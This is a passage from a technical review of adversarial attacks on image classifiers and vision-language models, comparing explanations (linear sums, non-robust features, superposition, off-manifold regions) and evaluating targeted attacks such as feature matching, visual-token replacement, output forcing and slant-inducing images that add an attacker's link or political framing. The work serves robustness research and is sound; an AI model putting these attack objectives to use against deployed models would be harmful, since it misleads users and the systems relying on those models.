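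It refutes the claim that the original and the altered image share one linear region. Small changes probably still add up, because this only requires most pixel values to keep pushing the score in the same direction along the path. The success of the single step suggests that they often do, and projected gradient descent recomputes the directions where they do not.

The sum explains why an alteration aligned with the weights has a large effect. A more serious gap, it seems, is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns nobody can recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and the most effective alteration raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person would see no obvious connection between that alteration and either digit.

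### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for such weights in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, even if it means nothing to a person. Some of these patterns, known as *non-robust features*, are so faint that a small change to the pixels can remove the one that goes with "dog" and add the one that goes with "cat". On this account, the altered photograph of a dog contains real evidence of a cat that only networks use.

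In their best-known experiment, the researchers altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned. To a person, the images simply looked mislabelled, such as dogs marked "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary, unaltered images correctly, according to the summary by Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The second network could not have learned anything about real cats from the alterations if they had been meaningless glitches of the first network.

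This is strong evidence that alterations carry usable information about the target class, but weaker evidence about the form of that information. Gorton and Lewis reply that the same result would follow if an alteration activated a mixture of useful internal features that interfere with one another. The second network would then learn something true about cats, even if natural photographs contained no separate faint "cat pattern".

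Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a feature's brittleness depends on how a network represents it, rather than being a property of the feature itself. The same feature can be brittle in one network and robust in another that keeps it separate from the directions that determine the answer.

They also built an artificial task in which each input is a list of numbers. Each number counts as evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest total. The task contains no patterns that predict the label without helping to define it, at least when the inputs are independent. Networks trained on it still had adversarial examples. Non-robust features therefore can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, though this result reveals little about how much they contribute in photographs.

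### Features that share directions

The interference in both replies comes from *superposition*, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

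$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the internal vector. The sum on the right is interference. It usually stays small, because an ordinary image activates few of the features.

An attacker can alter an image so that it slightly activates many features that overlap with "cat". Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the alteration strengthens each of them by 0.05. Each then adds 0.005 to the "cat" reading, for a total of 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. Superposition also helps explain the strange weights, because pixels that have nothing to do with cats affect the "cat" reading when their features overlap with it.

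The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied networks small enough for researchers to know every feature. The networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They made the features rarer, which caused the networks to pack more of them into each dimension. When they repeated the original type of attack, vulnerability had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of features per dimension.

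Rarer features also change the test data, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, if anything, make the networks less vulnerable. When they ran the test in reverse, training on altered inputs lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, and the resistant networks had about half the interference of the ordinary ones. However, vulnerability dropped where features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

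In their artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues could predict the best alteration for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$. It is proportional to $W^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$, where $W$ maps the input to the internal space and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the network's readout directions for the two classes. This has the same form as the weight vector for CLIP above. The alterations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

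The formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match alone does not show that superposition is the cause. A more telling test used a network with as many dimensions as classes. This network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because changing its answer required changing the true class too.

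The evidence from real vision models is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, the type of network that many CLIP image encoders use, on small photographs in ten classes. They compressed the final representation to between 2 and 10 dimensions. An alteration that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To test whether overlapping directions explained such side effects, they correlated the change each attack caused in a class's score with that class's overlap in the final layer, excluding the original and target classes.

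| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correlation between attack and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the best fit comes from a network that misclassifies two pictures in five. Shi and colleagues also note that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the networks got wider. Removing the overlap in the artificial task stopped the attacks, but here they kept working even though most of the overlap in the final layer had disappeared. Superposition in earlier layers may explain why, or there may be another cause.

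Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without one and strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So superposition may matter even in networks that seem wide enough to avoid it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

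Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. Their evidence from a full-sized network is indirect, because nobody knows the true features of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each internal vector as a combination of a few learned directions. It reconstructed the vectors of attack-resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Images altered by projected gradient descent also activated an average of 351 learned directions in the last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary images, but images altered by the one-step attack activated only 128.

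Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other reason why reconstruction would improve. But resistant networks may have more regular activations, which would also make reconstruction easier. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested for such confounds.

The main objection comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce it everywhere. They tested this with a different count, also based on sparse autoencoders. If $p_i$ is the share of total activation that falls on learned direction $i$, the effective number of features is

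$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally active directions give a count of 10. If one direction dominates, the count is close to 1.

Training against attacks raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. With two classes, the number rose to as much as double. With ten, it fell by up to 60%, though wide networks still gained features. In ResNet-18, trained on small photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Networks with spare capacity apparently became more resistant by adding features.

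This shows that fewer features don't always mean more resistance. Interference could still be a cause, because a network could represent more features and still keep them away from the directions that determine its answers. Bereska and colleagues describe their count as a proxy better suited to comparisons than to measuring the literal number of features. The two ResNet results rest on different training data and different proxies, so neither refutes the other. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or widespread in deep networks, which seems fair.

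### Regions where ordinary images do not lie

The remaining explanation is that altered images can land outside the part of the embedding space that ordinary images occupy, often called the *manifold*. Training shapes the model's behaviour on the manifold and leaves the rest of the space largely unconstrained. An attack searches for a wrong answer, and nothing in its objective keeps the embedding on the manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, because classifiers work well on natural data but fail at points that such data rarely reach.

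Malik and colleagues propose that, in CLIP, altered images land in narrow regions off the manifold. Their main evidence is that weak noise moves the embeddings of altered images slightly less than those of ordinary ones, while strong noise moves them much further. The difference largely disappears in models trained to resist attacks. These results suggest that altered and ordinary images have different surroundings, although sensitivity to noise doesn't directly measure a region's shape.

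Malik and colleagues also projected the movements onto two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The attacks form a cluster far to one side, so they apparently move different images in a similar direction. Strong noise moves both ordinary and altered images towards the opposite side, where their points overlap. Malik and colleagues interpret this overlap as the altered images returning to the ordinary area.

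The plot cannot show this, because each point represents a movement and not a position. Suppose an attack moves an embedding by $A$. Strong noise then moves the original by $N$ and the altered version by $M$. Afterwards the two are separated by

$$A+M-N$$

If $M$ and $N$ are equal, the separation is still $A$, so the noise has not brought the images closer together. Two clouds with the same centre imply that $M$ and $N$ are equal, on average and in the two plotted dimensions. Strong noise moves altered images farther and restores many correct answers. Both are better evidence of a return, the first because $M$ must differ from $N$ for the gap to close.

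Any two-dimensional projection also leaves out most of the embedding space's dimensions. The points (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) coincide when only their first two coordinates are plotted, yet they lie 12 apart. CLIP embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so a plot can miss such distances in the same way. Clusters that are separate in the plot are also separate in the full space, but clusters that overlap in the plot may be far apart. The plot does not show whether a region is narrow or whether any ordinary images lie nearby.

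In addition to the plot, Malik and colleagues report distances in the embedding space itself. Altered images are further from the ordinary ones on average, and as noise increases, their distance approaches that of ordinary images with the same noise. However, images equally far from the ordinary ones may still be in different parts of the space. Heavy noise might also give all pictures similar CLIP embeddings simply because they are noisy.

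A more basic objection is that an image's label can change without the image leaving the ordinary area. With a typical lead, a tiny displacement in the right direction would be enough. Attacks probably end up far away because they keep optimising after the answer has changed. If so, the off-manifold account is better at describing where a strong attack ends up than at explaining why a weak one works. Stevinson and colleagues also mention earlier work that separates adversarial examples on the manifold from those off it, so an adversarial example does not have to leave the manifold.

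### Rivals, larger models and contrastive training

These accounts are more compatible than titles such as "not bugs, they are features" and "not bugs, they are superposition" suggest. The linear explanation gives the size of the effect for a given set of weights. Superposition and non-robust features are two possible reasons why the weights respond to patterns that people cannot interpret. If superposition is responsible, leaving the manifold is a natural by-product because, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, an attack combines features in ways that natural images do not.

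Ilyas and colleagues' account implies that an altered dog photograph contains patterns that also indicate cats in natural images. Under superposition, the alteration may instead consist of traces of many other things that happen to add up to "cat" inside a particular network. Both could be true of the same image, and the experiment with wrong labels does not distinguish between them.

The accounts differ more clearly on whether larger models should be more robust. The linear sum depends on the number of pixel values, not the number of parameters. If the weight vector has a fixed length and all its weights have equal magnitude, doubling the width and height of the image doubles the possible shift, whatever the size of the network. If non-robust features are the cause, size should not help much either, because a larger model can exploit more faint patterns. Under superposition, a larger model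 should be more robust if its extra dimensions reduce the crowding of features, but not if it fills them with new features. The off-manifold account makes no clear prediction about size, but it implies that training must cover the space around ordinary images, as adversarial fine-tuning attempts to do.

Wani and colleagues' finding that larger vision-language models were no more stable is weak evidence against the idea that extra dimensions would reduce the problem. They compared model sizes using rotations, shifts and text overlays, which are not designed to find the overlapping directions that an attacker would use.

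If the main problem is the data, changing the training objective should matter little, since any objective that rewards prediction will also reward using faint patterns. CLIP's contrastive objective might even add to the problem, for two reasons that are still speculative. To pick out a picture's caption among thousands of others, an encoder can use any clue, perhaps including compression traces typical of a certain website. Captions also mention far more things than ImageNet has categories, and CLIP has to fit them all into one embedding, which should make them overlap more.

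CLIP's tiny leads matter only relative to how far a given pixel change moves the embedding. A classifier with larger scores may have proportionally larger shifts, so tiny leads alone don't prove that CLIP is especially weak. Cui and colleagues found that one CLIP model's accuracy collapsed almost completely under attack, but this doesn't prove it either. Conventional classifiers also fail at very small budgets, and once accuracy is close to zero, a weaker model cannot do noticeably worse. A fair test would train the same encoder on the same pictures, once with labels and once with captions, and compare the smallest budget at which each version begins to fail.

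## Steering an image towards a chosen meaning

An attacker who can move an image's embedding far still has to choose a goal. Some attacks push the embedding away from its current position but don't control where it ends up. Others pull it towards the embedding of another image or text, without fixing the exact words the model outputs. A third kind forces the model to output a fixed text, regardless of where the embedding ends up.

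### Pushing, pulling and forcing

Let $e(x)$ be the internal vectors of image $x$ and $d$ a distance between such vectors. An attack that pushes the image away looks for the alteration $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(e(x+\delta),\,e(x)\big)$$

This objective doesn't specify a target meaning. In the earlier two-dimensional drawing, it would favour the move to −30°, which leaves the answer at "dog". In a real model, a long move usually ruins the description, but the attacker cannot choose what replaces it.

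An attack that pulls the image towards a target $x_{\text{tgt}}$ solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(e(x+\delta),\,e(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

The target embedding is fixed, but when changes to the image must be small, the altered image's embedding rarely reaches it. The objective doesn't determine which differences from the target remain. For example, two altered images may be equally far from the target in embedding space, with one embedding still reflecting the original's main object and the other its background.

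To force the text $y_1,\dots,y_K$ as the answer to a question $q$, an attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P\big(y_k\mid y_{<k},\,x+\delta,\,q\big)$$

Altering an image so that the model gives a chosen answer constrains its reply to only one question. The image's representation may end up anywhere that produces that answer, and the model may still answer other questions truthfully. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a perturbation budget of 4/255 made the model LLaVA output a fixed string with 94% success but did not make it consistently assert a false fact.

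*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) compared pushing an image away from its original meaning with pulling it towards a chosen one, using 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs and four open models. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, pushing changed the meaning of the model's description in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. Pulling produced a description of the target in 41.2% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26.4% for FastVLM, 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Pushing scored higher partly because any wrong description counted as a success.

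The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but its results are a reason to doubt this. When the budget for altering the image quadrupled to 0.20, the success rate for Phi fell to 1.6% and the rate for Granite-Vision rose only to 45.9%. Every alteration that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so a larger budget cannot make the best achievable result worse. The search method probably limited the success rates, and a better one might steer these models more often.

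### Matching the features of an unrelated image

The pulling objective is about ten years old. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source photograph until its features at a chosen layer resembled those of an unrelated "guide" photograph. With a budget of 10/255, the classifier CaffeNet assigned the guide's class to 95% of 100 altered images and the source's class to none, although the objective used no class labels. Several other networks assigned the guide's class to 97% to 100% of altered images.

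The altered image matched the guide in more than its label. Near the output, it was on average only 12% as far from the guide as the source image had been. In 71% of cases, it had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide.

These altered images were also statistically similar to the guide's ordinary neighbours, whereas images altered only to change the label were not. This is partly true by construction, because anything close enough to an ordinary image will look ordinary. But it limits the off-manifold explanation from the previous section, since where an altered image ends up evidently depends on the attack's objective.

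When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the altered images covered at most a fifth of the distance to the guide image's representation. In the actual network, they could cover at least half of it in most layers. Small changes that add up linearly may therefore explain why an altered image gets a different label, but they don't seem to explain how its representation comes to match the guide's.

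The other test used a network with random weights. At the layer near the output, one version of this network was as easy to steer as the trained one, and 12% of the distance again remained. A random network has learned no patterns, so moving a representation to a chosen point cannot require non-robust features. These features may still help explain why that point has a particular meaning in a trained network.

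The method did not always work on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where the alteration sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible.

### One embedding, many tasks

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, extended the idea to targets that aren't images. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open models that place images, texts and sounds in a common embedding space. With $f$ and $g$ again standing for the image and text encoders, the objective for a chosen text $t$ is

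$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big)$$

Classifiers, search tools and image generators can all use the same image embedding. An attacker who shifts that embedding can mislead all of them, including applications the attacker does not know about.

The researchers paired 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels. The table gives the average similarity between image and label, and how often the model chose that label.

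| Image and label | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: label chosen | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, right label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Altered within 1/255, wrong label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Altered within 16/255, wrong label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

With a change of at most one step per pixel value, the wrong label already matched the photograph about twice as well as the right label normally does. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 17°, while a real photograph and its label are about 73° apart. In the idealised account of CLIP's modality gap, no image could have a similarity above 0.66 with any text. The comparison with ImageBind is rough but fair, because ImageBind's image encoder started out as a CLIP encoder. The altered images have apparently crossed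 the gap and lie closer to the text than any photograph normally would.

The false meaning carried over to a generator that draws pictures from ImageBind embeddings. When photographs were altered within a budget of 16/255, a separate classifier recognised the target in 64% of the pictures generated from them. It recognised the right object in only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs, because the generator was poor. The alterations had much less effect on the classifier itself, which still gave 77% of the altered photographs their original label, compared with 85% before the alteration.

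The attack also needed different amounts of drift for different tasks. In a variant that stopped early, a similarity of about 0.26 was enough to mislead ImageBind's classification in 98% of cases, but the generator almost never drew the target. At a similarity of 0.37, the generator drew the target in 38% of cases. Generation takes more drift because the embedding has to contain enough information about the target to draw it, whereas an image is misclassified as soon as the wrong description scores slightly higher than the others.

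The researchers also reported some success against Amazon's closed Titan embedding and found that JPEG compression undid most illusions unless the attacker had planned for it.

However, matching only a single embedding for the whole image does nothing to preserve the rest of the scene. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu et al., 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of an apple among books, pencils and alphabet blocks. When an attack matches the photograph's overall embedding to "a baseball", the model reports a baseball but gives unnatural answers about what lies around it. The paper's method instead paints a baseball into a copy of the photograph and matches the attacked image to that copy patch by patch.

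### Replacing every visual token

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied position-by-position matching to all the visual input that Qwen3-VL's language model receives. As described earlier, this input consists of four streams of visual tokens. Let $z_{s,i}(x)$ be the token at position $i$ of stream $s$, with $N$ positions per stream. The attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_{s,i}(x+\delta),\,z_{s,i}(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

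The attack moves each of the image's tokens towards the token at the same position in the target picture. Its objective contains no text, so the attack isn't tailored to any question.

The researchers formed 469 image pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The pairs covered 102 categories and ranged from closely related to very different subjects. For each altered image they asked four questions, each in a new conversation:

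1. What is the main object?
2. What does the image show, in one sentence?
3. Is there a [target] in the image?
4. Is there a [source] in the image?

A replacement counted as *complete* only if the model named the target as the main object, answered that the target was present and answered that the source was not. All answers also had to be linguistically valid. The one-sentence description was not part of this criterion, because it does not restrict which object the model presents as the main one.

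| Budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: target affirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |
| 16/255 | 72% | – | – | – |

With 469 pairs, the 38.2% figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so the rise with the budget is far too large to be due to chance. At a budget of 4/255, the model affirmed the target about twice as often as it met the full criterion.

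The attack does not account for every "yes" to the target, because COCO photographs often show several objects and the target may already be among them. The weakest attack in the study, at the smallest budget, hardly changed the model's other answers, but the model still affirmed the target in 8.1% of cases, which gives a rough baseline for the 35.0% at 2/255. Having several objects in a photograph can also make the attack look weaker than it is. If the target picture also contains the source object, even a perfectly replaced image would fail the fourth question.

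These results also make Zini and colleagues' 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL look less like evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues reached 66.1% on a larger version of that model, with a smaller budget and a stricter test. The two studies also used different photographs and matched different vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it fits the suspicion that the earlier figure was low because of the search method.

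An attacker can probably achieve more than 38.2% at 4/255. Complete replacement rose to 50.1% when the researchers matched only the three additional streams, and was 12.6% when they matched only the main one. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that exchanging only the additional streams changed no answers about an object's colour in two Qwen3-VL models. They exchanged tokens inside the model, which left the main stream untouched. An attack on the pixels cannot leave it untouched, because the encoder computes the main stream from the same intermediate features that supply the additional ones. Matching those features therefore probably moves the main stream as well. The 50.1% result shows that the additional streams make a good target for the search, but it does not show that the language model takes the object's identity from them.

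### Why video was easier

The same attack worked with even smaller changes on video. The researchers used 128 pairs of five-second clips and altered only the frames that the model samples. At 1/255, a budget that produced almost no complete replacements on photographs, complete replacement reached 35.9% on video, and the model affirmed the target in 70.3% of cases. At 2/255, these figures rose to 63.3% and 90.6%.

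The reason is unclear. The number of visual tokens does not explain it, because sampling 20 frames instead of 4 changed the success rate only slightly. The clips and photographs come from different collections, so the clips may have been easier cases. Qwen3-VL also groups frames in pairs, so each visual token of a video depends on two frames that the attacker can alter separately. The attacker cannot do this with a photograph, but nobody has tested whether the difference matters.

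### What the budgets leave out

These budgets apply to an attacker with full access to the model. The altered images were also saved without loss and reached the model at exactly the resolution for which the attack had computed them. Zhang and colleagues did not test the images on other models or after compression or resizing, which many websites apply to uploads. They present their budgets as the amount needed to change the meaning alone, and a usable attack would probably need more. The evidence covers two closely related models. On an older model, LLaVA-1.5, the search did not converge within the set number of steps.

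A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human judgments. This matters most for the open questions, because the third and fourth questions allow only "yes" or "no" and leave a judge little room for error. The rates at which the vision-language model affirmed the target are therefore probably more reliable than the rates of complete replacement.

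### Adding one meaning and removing another

The study also ran a fixed-output attack on the same image pairs, altering each image until the target's name became the most probable answer to the question about the main object. The rate of complete replacement levelled off at around 24% between budgets of 4/255 and 16/255.

At 4/255, output forcing beat token matching on the question for which it had optimised the image, but did worse on all the others. Its main weakness was that the model usually still affirmed the source object. On video at 2/255, the model affirmed the target in 60.2% of cases under output forcing but denied the source in only 28.9%, compared with 90.6% and 78.1% under token matching. When the model sampled 20 frames instead of 4, denial of the source fell from 51.6% to 20.3% under output forcing but barely changed under token matching. An attack that only has to produce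 one word can apparently leave most of the evidence for the source object in place, and more frames contain more of that evidence.

The plateau at 24% may partly be an artefact of early stopping. Output forcing stopped as soon as the target's name was the most probable answer, because further optimisation made the model's language worse. A larger budget therefore had no effect after that point. Token matching always ran for the full number of steps. A fairer comparison would let output forcing continue while penalising broken language.

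The opposite failure occurred with an adapted version of PA-Attack. The original method was designed to push representations away, but Zhang and colleagues changed its objective to pull them towards the target image. On photographs, the adapted attack achieved 0% complete replacement at every budget. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of cases in which the model denied the source grew from 7.5% to 30.9%, but the model named the target in fewer than 1%. On video at 16/255, the model denied the source in 74.2% of cases and named the target in 3.9%.

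The main text describes this baseline as having a global objective that doesn't match positions, but according to the appendix, the adapted version matches them one by one. It differs from token matching in that it uses one set of features from before the merger, weights positions unequally, searches differently and works at a higher resolution. Features from before the merger can't fully explain the 0%, because token matching achieved 47.1% with such features. The 0% is therefore poor evidence about which kind of objective works.

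It is better evidence that the original meaning can disappear without a new one taking its place. Output forcing often adds the target meaning while the source meaning remains, so losing the source and gaining the target are separate effects. Measuring the image's similarity to each description separately would show this difference, which a semantic margin would not.

The paper's categories also blur the distinction. "Source retention" covers every valid case in which the model doesn't affirm the target, even if the model also denies the source. Under PA-Attack, many images in this category had lost the source.

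### A path or a mixture

In the paper, *partial replacement* means that the model affirms the target but fails to name it, still affirms the source, or both. Under token matching, this happened with 42.4% of the photographs at 4/255. The share was about 26% at 2/255 and 34% at 8/255, calculated by subtracting complete replacements from all cases where the model affirmed the target. This rise and fall would be expected if many images pass through partial replacement on the way to complete replacement. Under output forcing, the share was 44.3% at 4/255, and larger budgets turned few of these cases into complete replacements.

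In such cases, the model often describes a single scene that combines both pictures, which Zhang and colleagues call *semantic fusion*. In one example, they altered a film clip to resemble a video of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but it also included the outdoor setting, the woman and the "SHALIMAR" watermark from the film. When asked for the main object, it answered "banana", which was in neither video.

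Fusion also occurs in images that pass the full test. After an attack that turned a dog into a cat, the model described the tabby cat from the target image lying on the sunlit stone steps from the source image. Complete replacement in this study therefore means that the object was replaced, though much of the original scene may remain. The evidence for fusion consists of examples, not counts, so it is unknown how often the scene remains.

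One could picture the altered image as a point on a path from one meaning to another, or as a mixture of two signals. Suppose that a token starts at $s_i$, that its target is $t_i$, and that the attack moves it part of the way:

$$z_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,s_i+\lambda_i\,t_i$$

If $\lambda_i$ is the same for every token, the whole image is partway along a path from the original to the target picture. If it is 1 for some tokens and 0 for others, some regions resemble the target and others the original.

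The attack's objective can have the same value whether every token moves partway to its target or some tokens reach their targets and the rest don't move. Suppose $s_i$ and $t_i$ have equal lengths and are at right angles. If every token is halfway from $s_i$ to $t_i$, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to its target. If 71% of the tokens have reached their targets and the rest have not moved, the average is also 0.71. Distinguishing these cases would require the similarity for each token, but the published results include only the model's answers.

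A path through the embedding space can itself produce a mixture, because one vector can represent several features at once. A token halfway between dog and cat may carry weakened evidence for both. The halfway point may also resemble some third thing. The "banana" could be an example, but the language model may instead have inferred a banana from features of a long object that someone is peeling.

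Most of the evidence favours a mixture. A language model might invent stone steps because cats often lie on them, but it could hardly guess the word on a watermark, so the word must have come from the original frames. At 4/255, the model named the target as the main object in 54.2% of the photographs, but only 38.2% met the full criterion. In most of the 16% where the model named the target but the full criterion was not met, it presumably also affirmed the source.

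Sabour and colleagues saw something similar when they reconstructed pictures from a network's internal features. Pictures from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers more like the guide. When they aimed the attack at a middle layer, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the two. Lower layers were also harder to match. At 10/255, about two thirds of the distance to the guide remained at an early layer, compared with 12% near the output. Qwen3-VL's language model receives features from intermediate levels of the encoder as well as the last one. A speculative explanation for the watermark is that details such as lettering survive in those intermediate features after the main object has changed.

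It makes little difference to the user which account is right, because either way the model fluently describes one plausible scene. An attack that fails the strict test can still produce a seriously wrong description.

### Same content, different slant

An alteration can also change how the model talks about the objects in an image without changing the objects themselves. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a chart showing a falling share price. One alteration made LLaVA describe the drop as a chance to buy, and another made it add a link chosen by the attacker. In both cases, LLaVA still discussed the falling price.

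The researchers generated questions $q_i$ about an image, along with answers $y_i^{(r)}$ that describe it with a chosen slant $r$. They then solved

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_i \log P\big(y_i^{(r)}\mid q_i,\,x+\delta\big)$$

This resembles output forcing, but it uses many questions whose answers depend on the picture, so a single fixed sentence cannot answer them all. The only constraint on the representation is that it must support relevant answers with the chosen slant.

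They tested 12 slants on 15 images and three models, using new questions for the evaluation. The table shows how often the answers had the desired slant. The figures in brackets show how often they did when the user gave a written instruction with an unaltered image.

| Slant | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 44% (61%) | 41% (68%) | 43% (36%) |
| Negative | 33% (16%) | 5% (25%) | 18% (2%) |
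| In Spanish | 80% (79%) | 21% (1%) | 37% (1%) |
| Republican | 45% (22%) | 18% (27%) | 27% (13%) |
| Democratic | 38% (15%) | 15% (37%) | 37% (10%) |
| Advertising an investment | 51% (36%) | 33% (9%) | 49% (1%) |

With an unaltered image and no instruction, the positive slant appeared in 11–18% of answers and the negative slant in 3–26%. The other four never appeared.

The paper overstates its results when it describes the alterations as comparable to written instructions for all twelve slants. The negative slant barely worked on LLaVA, and for InstructBLIP it was less common with the alteration (18%) than without it (26%). Beating a written instruction was also easy, because these older models often failed to follow one. The budget was 32/255, eight times the 4/255 that was enough for many replaced objects, and halving it cut the positive slant on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%.

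ChatGPT rated 96% to 98% of the answers as relevant to both the question and the original image, compared with 0% of the answers for images altered to produce harmful text regardless of the question. These figures again rely on one model's judgement, but the difference is large.

The average similarities in the paper imply that the embeddings of the altered images had moved by 90% to 92% of the cosine distance to an unrelated image, depending on the model. Ordinary changes such as blurring or flipping moved them by 68% to 78%. Measured by control drift, the altered images had nearly become different pictures, yet the models still answered questions about the original content. This is perhaps the clearest case of a large displacement without a matching change in the models' answers.

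Whether such an alteration causes semantic drift depends on the slant it gives the answer. An alteration that makes the model answer in Spanish doesn't change what the image means. It works like a hidden instruction, much as the readable text did in Wani and colleagues' experiment. A photograph of armed men is a harder case. LLaVA described them as soldiers in the unaltered image, as terrorists after one alteration and as a liberation army after another. All three answers describe fighters, so a margin between "soldiers" and "a kitchen" would probably change little. A list of descriptions that included "terrorists" and "freedom fighters" might reveal the shift, but only someone who already suspected that kind of slant would know to include them.

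## Where inside the model the interpretation changes

Researchers use two methods to find which part of a model, from the encoder to the language model, carries the shift in meaning. One is to compare the internal vectors of the original and altered images and record where they diverge. The other is to change the vectors at one place in the model and check whether the answer changes. Only the second method can show that a place affects the answer, because a vector may contain information that later layers never use.

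The best-understood alteration is the *typographic attack*, which visibly adds the name of a wrong object to the picture. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a cat that CLIP labels as a goose because the word "Goose" is on it.

### Neurons, heads and features

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described single units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) credits them with showing that a simple text overlay can change CLIP's classification to the label an attacker chooses. A shared unit would help explain this, because if a goose and the word "goose" activate it equally, its activation doesn't distinguish the two for later layers. But such a unit doesn't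 explain how information about the letters gets from one corner of the image into the embedding.

*Attention heads* move this information. The CLIP encoders in these studies keep one vector for each image patch, plus a *class token*, the vector from which CLIP computes the image's embedding. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every vector and adds the weighted mix to the class token. The layer also has an MLP, which transforms each vector separately.

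Every component adds its output to what is already there, so the final class token is a sum:

$$h=h_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{H}a_{\ell,i}(x)+m_\ell(x)\Big)$$

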